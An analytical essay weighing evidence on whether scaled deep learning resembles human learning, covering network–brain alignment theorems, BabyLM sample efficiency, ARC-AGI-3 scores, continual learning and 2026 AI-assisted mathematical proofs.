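Two networks are weakly aligned if a linear formula converts the activity of a layer in one into the activity of a layer in the other. Brain predictivity roughly measures this. Strong alignment also requires each unit in one network to have a counterpart in the other, though the order or scale of the units may differ. Suppose a layer of network A has two units, one for how much a picture suggests wheels and one for how much it suggests wings. The two units in network B give the sum of those quantities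 and wheels minus wings. A picture that produces 3 and 1 in network A then produces 4 and 2 in network B. You can recover A's numbers from B's, since half the sum of 4 and 2 is 3 and half their difference is 1. The networks are therefore weakly aligned, but they are not strongly aligned because no unit in network B stands for wheels alone.

The two definitions come apart easily in a single layer, but not when the networks go on to process the result. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero between layers. Take three pictures, one with only wheels, one with only wings and one with both:

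| Picture | Network A | Network B | Network B after negatives become zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels only | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Wings only | 0, 1 | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

Network A has no negative numbers here, so nothing in it changes. A blank picture gives zeros in both networks, so if a linear formula still connected them, B's response to the picture with both would be the sum of its responses to the other two, which is 2, 1. B's actual response is 2, 0, so the two networks are no longer linearly related. Two networks can stay weakly aligned from one layer to the next only if their units correspond, at least the units that the next layer uses.

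This gives the first theorem. If two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, at least a fraction *m*/*d* of the units have an exact counterpart, where *d* is the number of units in the layer and *m* is the smallest number of units with which a network of that design could do the task. A task is hard, in this sense, if *m* is large. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task needs at least 600, at least 60% of the units must match.

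The second theorem explains why the layers would be aligned. If two networks contain no redundant units and agree at their last layer, then, apart from rare exceptions, they must also agree at the layer before it, and so on back towards the input. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering". Something like this happens in practice. When researchers train several image networks of the same design from different random starting weights, the networks match closely just before each step that sets negative values to zero, less closely just after it, and closely again at the next layer.

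### Do the theorems apply to brains?

Yamins and Nayebi think convergence between networks and brains is "probably inevitable" for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. These conditions are demanding, and nobody has shown that a brain meets them.

One condition is that the networks have similar architectures. The proofs cover networks that compute weighted sums and then apply a simple rule like the one above. The networks can have different numbers of units and layers, as long as their stages can be paired up. The proofs also extend to most parts of a transformer, the design behind LLMs. But brain cells send pulses over time, and visual areas send signals backwards as well as forwards. Similar results may hold for such systems, but these theorems don't establish that.

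The networks must also be minimal. A layer may contain several units that do the same job, or units that the rest of the network ignores, and such units don't need counterparts. Trained networks often have far more weights than their task seems to require. Yamins and Nayebi answer that the relevant count is of units, not weights, and that the task may still need most of the units in a layer. They point out that language models keep predicting text better as they get larger, which suggests that the extra units are useful. They speculate that natural selection removes redundancy from brains because redundancy wastes energy. One could test the claim about networks by shrinking a layer until performance drops, but the claim about brains remains a guess.

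The requirement of a shared task seems the hardest to meet. Two networks that sort the same photographs into the same 1,000 categories have the same task, whereas a monkey uses its eyes to find food, judge distances and read other monkeys' moods. The tasks of a child and an LLM that predicts text differ even more. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the looser idea that networks trained on different kinds of data about the same world become alike because the world is the same. Yamins and Nayebi note that the resemblance in such cases is much weaker, and that nobody has yet proved anything comparable about it.

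Real systems also agree only approximately, and small disagreements at the last layer can grow on the way back. The theorem for this case guarantees that the share of matching units is at least

1 − e²L² / ((1 − θ)²d)

one layer back, where *e* is the disagreement at the last layer, θ is how exact a match has to be, and *L* is how much the disagreement can grow from one layer to the next. With 1,000 units, *e* = 0.1, θ = 0.9 and *L* = 2, at least 99.6% of the units one layer back must match. Each further layer multiplies the subtracted part by another L², or 4. Five layers back, the formula gives a number below zero, so it guarantees nothing. These values are invented, and Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated the real ones. Visual cortex has several stages between V1 and IT, so the guarantee could be worth a lot or nothing at all, depending on numbers nobody has.

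The theorems therefore make the resemblance between networks and visual cortex less surprising, but they don't show that it had to happen. They are also slightly at odds with the plateau, because if a hard task forces systems to become alike, one might expect the best networks to keep getting more like the brain. Defenders can reply that the brain didn't evolve to recognise objects in photographs, or that the remaining gap mostly reflects differences between individual animals.

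### Can a good score hide a different mechanism?

Yamins and Nayebi call the search for the right similarity measure "a bit moot", but other researchers find that the choice matters a great deal. Some measures skip the fitting step and compare geometry. Researchers calculate how different the responses to each pair of pictures are, first in the network and then in the brain, and check whether the two sets of differences agree. Shen's team used a related measure.

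Geometric measures are stricter, but duplicate units can distort them. Suppose a layer has one unit for wheels and one for wings. A picture with only wheels and a picture with only wings each lie at a distance of 1 from a blank picture. If the layer has nine identical wheel units instead, the wheels picture lies at a distance of 3 and the wings picture still at 1, although the layer contains no new information. The copies would make no difference to a fitted linear formula. Yamins and Nayebi cite a comparison in which different measures tended to favour the same models, but with correlations of only 0.64 to 0.73, so one model can easily look more brain-like than another on one measure and less so on a different one.

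Fitting has the opposite weakness, because it can make the wrong model look right. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this with 20 vision networks and 4.5 million human judgments about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They fitted each network to the human answers, then used one network at a time to generate artificial answers that varied as much as people's do. When they fitted all 20 networks to these artificial answers, the network that had produced them came first less than 80% of the time, even with millions of answers.

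Guessing at random would be right 5% of the time, so the method is informative. But the best-fitting model was the wrong one more than a fifth of the time, and the conditions were favourable because the right model was always among the candidates, whereas no candidate in a real comparison is a brain. The experiment used judgments rather than brain recordings, whose noise is harder to imitate, so the error rate for brain predictivity could be higher or lower.

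Very different training can also lead to about equally good predictions of brain recordings. Early layers predict early visual areas and late layers predict later ones, but this does not mean that the brain must process images in the same strict sequence. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained networks directly on fMRI responses from four visual areas, V1 to V4. A network with a separate branch for each area could predict the responses accurately without learning such a sequence. According to *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters*, networks trained only on fMRI data predict responses in areas specialised for things like faces and bodies about as well as the best networks trained on visual tasks.

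Some of the score doesn't depend on training. Gokce and Schrimpf found that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, already score fairly high with random weights. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) reports that untrained networks matched V1 in three people at least as well as trained ones, and that training made the match worse. In a later area that responds to objects, training with backpropagation improved the match a little. The study used small networks and a geometric measure, so it doesn't overturn the larger studies. But these results do mean that a fair part of the resemblance in early vision comes from the design engineers chose and is present before training.

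### From similar representations to similar learning

Comparisons between trained networks and brain recordings give the critics little reason to change their minds, because their main worry is about how systems learn. Tsvi and Byrnes could accept that a vision network and a visual cortex end up with much the same features and still hold that deep learning lacks the brain's way of acquiring new ones.

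*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) kept the network the same and changed only how it learned, comparing backpropagation with three alternatives meant to be more realistic for a brain. One sends the error back through fixed random connections, one has layers predict each other's activity, and one strengthens or weakens connections according to the timing of pulses. If brain scores could identify the brain's learning rule, one of the four should stand out clearly and reliably. But in the companion study of the same four rules, two of them switched order after the researchers fixed a defect, and none beat the untrained network in V1 by a clear margin. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the learning rule, because backpropagation still trained the final layers in at least two of the alternatives.

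Under both main explanations for the resemblance, systems can reach similar representations by very different routes. Dittrich and Kinne (2025) argue in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency* that any system with limited resources has to compress what it perceives. A shortcut such as "cows stand on grass" needs more and more exceptions as the surroundings change, so both evolution and training favour features that stay reliable. They also raise a simpler possibility, that brains and networks see similar images and do similar tasks, and that engineers gave the networks a suitable design.

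The contravariance theorems also concern finished solutions and place almost no restriction on how a system found them. The stronger the theorems are, the less we can infer about learning from a brain-like representation. If every system that masters a hard task has to end up with similar units, finding those units in a network shows that it has mastered the task, which you could have learned by testing it. Similarly, someone who memorised a city's streets from a map may know them as well as someone who explored them on foot, but only the explorer has shown that they could learn the streets of an unmapped city.

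So the recordings support the first scaling claim in a limited form. For recognising objects, training finds some of the same features as evolution and development. The recordings don't show that training has found an equally good way of learning. Testing that requires measuring how much experience systems need to learn something new.

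## Do trained networks learn from as little data as people do?

Children learn to talk from far less language than LLMs need. Sample efficiency, or how much a system learns from a given amount of data, is the most direct evidence available on whether brains and networks learn in similar ways. But the comparison is imperfect, because how much a system learns also depends on what it starts with, and a newborn's brain, unlike an untrained network, doesn't start from random weights.

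### Counting the words

By about age five, children handle grammar much as adults do. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, estimate that a child has heard roughly 50 million words by then. Many children probably hear less. *AI Learning Efficiency* reaches 105 million words by age four only by assuming that a child hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, and it suggests the real number is 10 to 100 times lower.

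Companies rarely say how much text they use to train their newest models. Meta reported training Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which is about 11 trillion words at roughly 1.3 tokens per English word.

| Learner | Words | Compared with a five-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Child by age five | 50 million | 1 |
| Very high estimate for a four-year-old | 105 million | 2 |
| Llama 3 | 11 trillion | 220,000 |

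*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives a smaller gap of 1,000 to 10,000 times, which fits the LLMs of a few years earlier. Either way, the ratio compares learners that end up knowing different things, since Llama 3 also learned programming, several languages and a lot of law and medicine. It would be fairer to train a network on as many words as a child encounters and see how well it does.

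### The BabyLM Challenge

In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, entrants train a language model on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. The standard training collection includes conversations with children, children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

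The main grammar test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people score about 90%, and the pooled judgments of 20 people reach 96%. The best BabyLM model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million.

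That model, GPT-BERT, won in 2024 by training on both predicting the next word and filling in hidden words. Many entrants have instead ordered the data from simple to complex, as children get it, but ordering by hand hasn't consistently helped. In 2025, the entry with the best language scores in the 10-million-word track focused on hiding words that the model predicted poorly. In the 100-million-word track, the organisers' retrained copies of GPT-BERT still beat every new entry on language tasks, according to Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*.

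Some of the 2025 models roughly matched a 70-billion-weight Llama model on BLiMP, but they fell well short of both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Charpentier and colleagues also single out a study in which models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a remark breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, for instance by being irrelevant.

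An AI research system called Qiushi Engine, which ran its own experiments, built the model that led the 10-million-word leaderboard in September 2026. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that the model averaged 42.25 across nine measures, while the best entry from anyone else averaged 41.80. On a test of physical common sense, the top ten entries scored between 36% and 41%, where guessing would have scored 37.5%. A network can learn much of grammar from as many words as a child encounters, but it learns almost nothing about how objects behave.

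### Two readings of the same result

In his 2025 exchange with Tsvi, Abram Demski agreed that LLMs need far more data than people and said he would expect a longer wait for AGI if this were permanent. But the BabyLM competition had changed his mind and made him doubt that the gap was fundamental. Its entrants had reached about the level of GPT-2 with about as much text as a person learns from, just by adjusting the architecture and training on the data more times. He argued that the big companies can use the same methods when they run short of text.

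Tsvi replied, "so it does much worse, you're saying?" Demski himself estimated that GPT-2 wrote at a middle-school level, and the model was six years old at the time of this exchange.

Demski and Tsvi agree about the facts but differ over what the improvements predict. Demski has good evidence that standard training wastes data. In the results that Bazin and colleagues collected, a GPT-2 network trained on 100 million words to predict the next word scored 75% on BLiMP, whereas a network trained to fill in hidden words scored 80% with a tenth of the data. But later results favour Tsvi, since recent gains have been small and nobody has shown that combining the improvements would let a network learn as efficiently as a child.

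The organisers also found that in-context learning didn't develop reliably on so little text. They cite research showing that the circuits it needs appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 20 to 40 times what the larger BabyLM track allows. If training does build a good inner learner, it apparently needs more words than a child hears, at least with current methods.

### Why might children need less?

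One explanation for the gap between people and networks is innate knowledge. Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that the sentences a child hears fit endless possible grammars, so children must be born with limits on which ones they consider. The genome is far too small to store a language, but it could hold limits of this kind. BabyLM networks have no such limits specific to language, and they do worst on the constructions that Chomsky's followers emphasise. To turn "the dog that can swim is barking" into a question, you have to move "is" and leave "can" alone. GPT-2 networks barely beat chance on such questions, and did no better with 50 million words than with 10 million. Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models haven't refuted Chomsky, but that the failure of present networks doesn't prove him right. If he is right, part of the gap comes from what evolution had already put in place,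 so the gap is weaker evidence of how well brains learn.

Children also see, touch and act, and hear words while looking at the things those words name. People who share Yann LeCun's view would say that a count of words leaves out most of a child's data. BabyLM has tested a small part of this idea by letting models train on captioned pictures. No such entry beat the organisers' own picture models in 2024, and the only one in 2025 did worse than them. Those picture models also scored lower on language than the best text-only models. However, the organisers think the ready-made image data they supply may hold these models back. A captioned photograph is also a poor substitute for physical experience, such as dropping a cup. Children born blind learn to talk too, which suggests that sight isn't essential for grammar. I would most expect experience of the world to matter on the test of physical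 common sense.

Demski also points to size, though he relies on it less than on the BabyLM results. Larger networks generally learn more from the same data, and he compares current LLMs to a parrot that has studied the whole internet. The organisers' GPT-BERT for the 100-million-word track has about 120 million weights, whereas a human brain has about 800,000 times as many synapses. Simply enlarging a BabyLM wouldn't test the idea, because a big network trained on little text tends to memorise it. Charpentier and colleagues found no strong link between compute and scores in the two text-only tracks, but all the entries were tiny by industry standards.

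Going over the same data repeatedly helps the networks, which makes the gap between them and people look smaller than it is. In 2024, models that made more passes over the data did better. The organisers defended the repetition by arguing that people can revisit their memories, but Bazin and colleagues object that they gave no evidence for the comparison. Since 2025 the rules have allowed about ten passes, so a model in the larger track can process a billion words, 20 times what a five-year-old has heard.

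The remaining possibility is that the brain uses a better learning rule. Bazin and colleagues think children and LLMs work differently, partly because the type of training text hardly matters to the networks' performance. GPT-2 networks scored the same on BLiMP after 4.3 million words of conversation with children as after the same amount of Wikipedia, though children learn only from speech. This is suggestive, but BLiMP may be too coarse to detect a difference between the two. Wilcox (2025), reporting on the first BabyLM Challenge, says models can learn robust grammar from a human amount of text, though not yet by mechanisms plausible for a brain. Since changing the training task helped so much while gradient descent stayed the same, the learning rule can't explain the whole gap. No experiment has yet shown how much of the rest is due to the learning rule and how much to inborn structure.

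### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

BabyLM measures learning from scratch. A worker in a new job draws on what they already know, and for AGI it may matter more how quickly a trained system learns something unfamiliar. The ARC-AGI tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet devised, measure this. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

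The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. The score depends partly on how many actions a player needs, so blind trial and error does badly. The human standard was at first the second-best player's action count. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this standard depended too much on luck, because one early choice could put the best count out of reach. The latest comparison uses the median among people who finished the level.

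In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays and found a common failure, in which the models saw correctly what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. Four months later, AI had caught up with people on the benchmark. The table gives scores for two set-ups. In the standard one, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning and runs with its developer's own tools.

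| Model, 2026 | Standard set-up | Developer's memory tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results* and, for the later models in the standard set-up, from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. With the memory tools, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually needs about as many actions as a person, though ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient.

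This is strong evidence against the claim that LLMs can't learn new rules from little experience, but weaker evidence that they learn as people do. GPT-6 Astra had already been trained on an enormous amount of data, and although the scored games weren't public, developers could practise on similar public games. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted. The games are also small, with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize doesn't regard success at them as proof of AGI.

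These results make pretraining look more like evolution than like a childhood. Training takes far more data than a child gets, but it can produce a network that then learns from very little, at least in a closed game. Critics who argue that deep learning lacks sample efficiency now have to specify whether they mean the training process or the trained network.

### Does the learning last?

After a game, GPT-6 Astra's weights are the same as before. A person who learns a game still knows it next week, and builds on it. Continual learning means lasting learning from experience after deployment, and developers imitate it in several ways:

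- A long context keeps everything from the current session in front of the model. When space runs out, software can replace the older part with a summary, which developers call compaction.
- Memory files hold notes that the model writes and later rereads, even in a new session.
- Retraining puts records of earlier work into the training data of the next version, so that the weights do change, but only when the company trains again.

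An agent's score on ARC-AGI-3 can depend heavily on what it retains from earlier in a game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 tripled its score when it could keep its earlier reasoning and use compaction. With those settings, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes an agent built from a smaller, openly available model. As it plays, the agent records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard without any training on the test games.

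Notes work well for rules that fit on a page. They seem less suited to what someone learns from ten years in a trade, much of which they couldn't write down. The files also grow, and the model has to find the right note and interpret it again each time.

### Byrnes's objection to learning by imitation

Steven Byrnes thinks that no amount of imitation will give LLMs true continual learning. A critic raised the good objection that humanity's knowledge grew over thousands of years mainly because each generation taught the next, and that LLMs can do something similar. If a million copies of one model each worked for a week and the company trained the next model on the results, it would be training on about 19,000 years of experience, so it may not matter that no single copy retains what it learned.

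Byrnes replied that this amounts to training a model on its own output, which by itself teaches it nothing. Prediction training pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data. If the data was sampled from those same probabilities, the two already agree, so on average there is nothing to correct.

The problem gets worse when developers set the model to favour its likelier answers, as they often do. If the model gives one answer a 60% chance and another 40%, a common setting squares these numbers and rescales them to add up to 100%, so the first answer appears 69% of the time. Training the model on that output and repeating the process raises the figure to 84%, then 96%, so the model becomes almost certain without learning anything about which answer is right.

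Byrnes grants that a model could think for a while, write up its conclusions and train only on those. He expects this to help a little at first. But some conclusions will be wrong, and training will build these errors into the weights, where they lead to further mistakes. He thinks the model would get worse over the long run.

Others in the discussion answered that developers wouldn't train on unchecked output. Agents doing real work run experiments, get test results and hear from the people they work for, so their records contain information from outside the model. This seems right wherever such checks exist. Byrnes's best response is that mathematicians built up their subject over centuries without proof-checking software, so people must be able to notice and fix their own errors without an external judge.

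An experiment from 2025 partly supports both positions. Zweiger and colleagues at MIT had a small LLM write its own study notes on short passages and train on them, then answer questions without seeing the passages. It got 47% right, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passages alone. The researchers had rewarded it for writing notes that led to correct answers, so the improvement depended on an outside check. As it trained on more passages, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones, a long-standing problem in neural networks called catastrophic forgetting.

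Byrnes's argument therefore holds for pure imitation, but it doesn't rule out continual learning in LLMs, because developers can combine imitation with rewards and checks. Forecasters should watch whether a deployed model can keep changing its weights for months while doing work that is hard to grade, and improve without losing what it knew.

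## Can systems trained this way produce new ideas?

A system can learn a new game in a few minutes without ever having an idea that people haven't already had. Critics of the extrapolation expected LLMs to be weak at producing new ideas, and some recorded their predictions before AI had proved any famous result. We can now compare those predictions with what happened in autumn 2026.

### What the critics said beforehand

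In 2023, readers asked Tsvi Benson-Tilsen what an LLM would have to do to make him expect AGI much sooner. He answered that, in a field short of good concepts, it would have to invent them about as fast as a human scientist does, and they would have to be about as good. He roughly agreed with a reader who took him to mean that, over the next three years, LLMs wouldn't produce a new and useful concept that caught on in an existing field, for instance through a widely cited paper.

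He deliberately set a high standard. New definitions in topology wouldn't impress him, because a short script could print thousands of them, and a few might even be useful. But he said it would be "pretty crazy" if an LLM had been the first to think of one of the standard notions of curvature. He later allowed that LLMs might form some impoverished concepts, though not many good ones.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a needed idea can remain undiscovered for a very long time. His explanation for why nobody had proved it was "I dunno! I guess it's hard." He didn't accept that billions of dollars from companies would necessarily have produced a proof. He also didn't accept that the proof had to be complicated, since many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a lot of work to find. He thought LLMs would probably help in the search for a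 new AI paradigm, but he didn't think they would be "in a fundamentally different category from those other helpful research tools", such as Google.

Even Abram Demski, arguing the other side that year, took seriously the possibility that LLMs can do things close to what is in their textbooks but are very bad at applying the same ideas to new cases.

### Solutions, techniques and concepts

A new idea can be a solution, a technique or a concept, and these are very different achievements. A solution settles a question someone has already posed. A technique is a new construction or method of proof, which a solution may or may not need. A concept changes how other people think about a subject, so that they keep using it for questions its inventor never considered.

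Tsvi's condition is about concepts, but most of the news in 2026 was about solutions. Someone who knows the field has to read a solution to tell whether it also contains a new technique.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians care about it mainly because the locations of those zeros determine how regularly prime numbers occur. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion. A standard formula estimates that number, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is wrong by at most about 1.1 million.

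Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude, its AI, had failed to prove the hypothesis but had improved a related bound in the attempt by extending mathematicians' existing ideas. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a full proof that he and Claude had found together.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had found an easier "toy setting" in which two quite different ideas worked together, and he steered the work towards the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

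His main example goes back to Stepanov, whose method proves a simpler relative of the hypothesis. To limit the number of points of a certain kind, you build a polynomial with a repeated zero at each one. The number of repeats is called the multiplicity. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each point accounts for ten of them, there are at most 100 points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity. Claude suggested imitating it with a long chain of theta lifts, a known construction that carries a highly symmetric function from one setting into another. Each link plays the role of some extra multiplicity. For a sum of length X, the chain should have √X links, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge expects that line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

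By this account, a person planned the work and the model contributed at least one decisive step. Alpöge admits that he doesn't know the mathematics behind the later parts well, so he is unlikely to have directed them in detail. But he works for the company that makes Claude, and he wrote the account within days of finishing.

Nobody yet knows how much of the proof is a new technique. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize the problem because solving it would surely take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that seemed unrelated. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks the proof is still too long and rough to tell whether it contains ideas that will work elsewhere.

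The number theorist Michael Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof for human readers. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a 265-page draft that reduces the argument to thirteen classical-looking statements, none of which the draft fully proves. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, cut the formal version from 17 million lines to 76,000, which should make it much easier to find whatever is new in it.

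### A new code for the Unique Games Conjecture

Theoretical computer science offers better evidence of a new technique. Suppose every town on a map needs a colour, and each road has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, you can find it easily by picking a colour for one town, following the rules along the roads, and starting again with another colour if you reach a contradiction. This method fails if even the best colouring breaks 1% of the rules.

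In 2002 Subhash Khot, then a doctoral student, conjectured that with enough colours it is NP-hard even to tell such a map from one where no colouring obeys more than 1% of the rules. (Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most experts believe there is none.) If he was right, it is also NP-hard to approximate many optimisation problems even slightly better than a standard method does.

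OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026, along with hundreds of other results. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports the first reactions of Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Proofs in this area typically write each town's colour as a long, redundant string of symbols, called a code, so that comparing a couple of symbols is likely to expose a false answer. Moshkovitz recognised neither of the familiar codes, the "long code" and the "short code", in the AI proof. She said it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", and called it "alien craziness".

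She sent these as text messages on the first night. She also found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", and complained that it relies on earlier work without explaining how it avoids known impossibility results. She still suspects there may be a proof with a more natural code. But few people are better placed to notice that a code is new, and a computer has checked the proof, so we know the strange construction works.

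At MIT, Dor Minzer and two doctoral students, Yumiao Fei and Shuo Wang, had been doing something similar by hand. Minzer had spent seven years on problems of this family, and the three had recently proved a related but weaker statement, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), their proof also needed a new code. Minzer heard on 11 September that OpenAI might have a proof of the full conjecture, and they posted their 95-page paper on 14 September so that the news wouldn't overshadow it. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) calls their result a milestone. So specialists regard inventing a code as real progress when people do it, and the AI did it for a stronger theorem.

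Khot, not the AI, posed the conjecture, though, and it shaped two decades of other people's research. By the definitions above, the conjecture was the concept and the strange code is a technique.

### Old ideas, newly connected

OpenAI's October release also included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis implies that the error in estimating the number of primes below N stays close to N^0.5. The quasi version only limits the error to about N raised to some fixed power below 1, but that was far more than anyone had proved. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine in *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that the vast majority of the full hypothesis's consequences follow from the quasi version.

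Experts had analyzed this proof in detail within two weeks, which makes it more informative than most. Mathematicians had long expected that any proof would have to introduce new concepts, but this one introduced none. It relies partly on techniques of Alexander Dunn's and Radziwiłł's, and Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

Both sides can cite this result. It is the clearest case so far of what Demski called the deductive closure of human knowledge, and it suggests that more can be reached within that closure than sceptics thought. It is also a clear example of Tsvi's missing update, because a task that seemed to require new concepts turned out not to. If the quasi-Riemann hypothesis can be proved without new concepts, then solving a famous problem is weaker evidence that a system can form them than almost anyone would have said in 2025.

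Byrnes can make a similar argument. In mid-2026, he played down AI's solution to the unit distance conjecture because mathematicians could understand it quickly with concepts they already had. The quasi-Riemann proof also fits that description, but the Unique Games proof does not, at least so far. It is unclear how much this difference matters, because even a proof built on familiar ideas can be unreadable if it is badly written.

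Another result from the October release counts against the view that LLMs only repeat received opinion. In 2007, Aaronson and a colleague asked whether a quantum computer with the right look-up table could quickly carry out any quantum operation. The answer from OpenAI's model was yes, the opposite of what most specialists expected.

### What a proof checker contributes

Alpöge published his proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks:

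1. Experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines without errors.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement, and not an easier one with the same name.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

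Only the first of these needs much human judgement, and it needs it once per problem, however many attempts follow.

An accurate checker helps a lot when correct answers are rare. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts. A perfect checker rejects the other 9,999. An expert who wrongly accepts 1% of bad attempts lets through about 100 wrong proofs along with the correct one, so an accepted proof has only about a 1% chance of being correct. The model is equally inventive in both cases, but nobody can tell from the expert's verdicts. A checker can also supply the reward in training.

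Even in mathematics, results are less reliable without formal proofs. OpenAI's October manuscripts came from an unreleased model, and only some had formal proofs. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, repeats the company's warning that some of the others "could have issues". According to Huxiu, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and patched 14 because of sign errors the day after publication, about 2% of the 722 it counts. By 9 October, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* was reporting "cracks" in the wall of proofs.

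A checker also can't test whether a theorem is interesting or a definition is worth having. If a model added a thousand pointless definitions to a valid proof, Lean would accept them all. So the training signal that has worked well for solutions, and probably for techniques, does much less to encourage good concepts.

Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about dangerous AI, as saying that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making AI better. That seems right, but some new ideas can't be tested quickly or definitively. Testing a new molecule may take a chemist months, and no test of a historian's new way of looking at a revolution would satisfy all other historians. Williams raises the possibility that AI could settle the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to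 plan a wedding.

### Research without a proof checker

Epoch AI's November 2026 test provides some of the best evidence on the other kind of work. None of the six recent models tested met Epoch's standard for its own employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They struggled to pick out the key findings, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

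That last weakness may explain some of the others. A model that can't tell a good research plan from a mediocre one has no basis for rejecting its first plan, and making more attempts won't help if it picks the wrong one. In mathematics, Lean rejects invalid proofs. If so, the models may be able to produce new ideas in other fields but lack the judgement to recognise them, which would be a narrower gap than Tsvi describes. Tsvi would probably answer that this judgement is a large part of what he means by understanding.

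The contrast between Epoch's results and the October proofs isn't quite fair. OpenAI used an unreleased model for the proofs, while outsiders can test mainly the models companies sell, so part of the difference may come from the models rather than the kind of work. OpenAI also published its successes without listing its failures, while Epoch counted both. And Epoch's tasks come from one small organisation, whose staff decided what good work looks like. Still, a model broadly as creative as a capable researcher should have met the standard on at least one of those tasks.

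### How the predictions have held up

In a quick reply, *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Gary Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that AGI has arrived. If it had, he argues, nobody would have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide the process. He doubts that current AI could have found the proof alone. He also points out that the proof runs to 250,000 pages and that nobody has drawn general lessons about mathematics from it.

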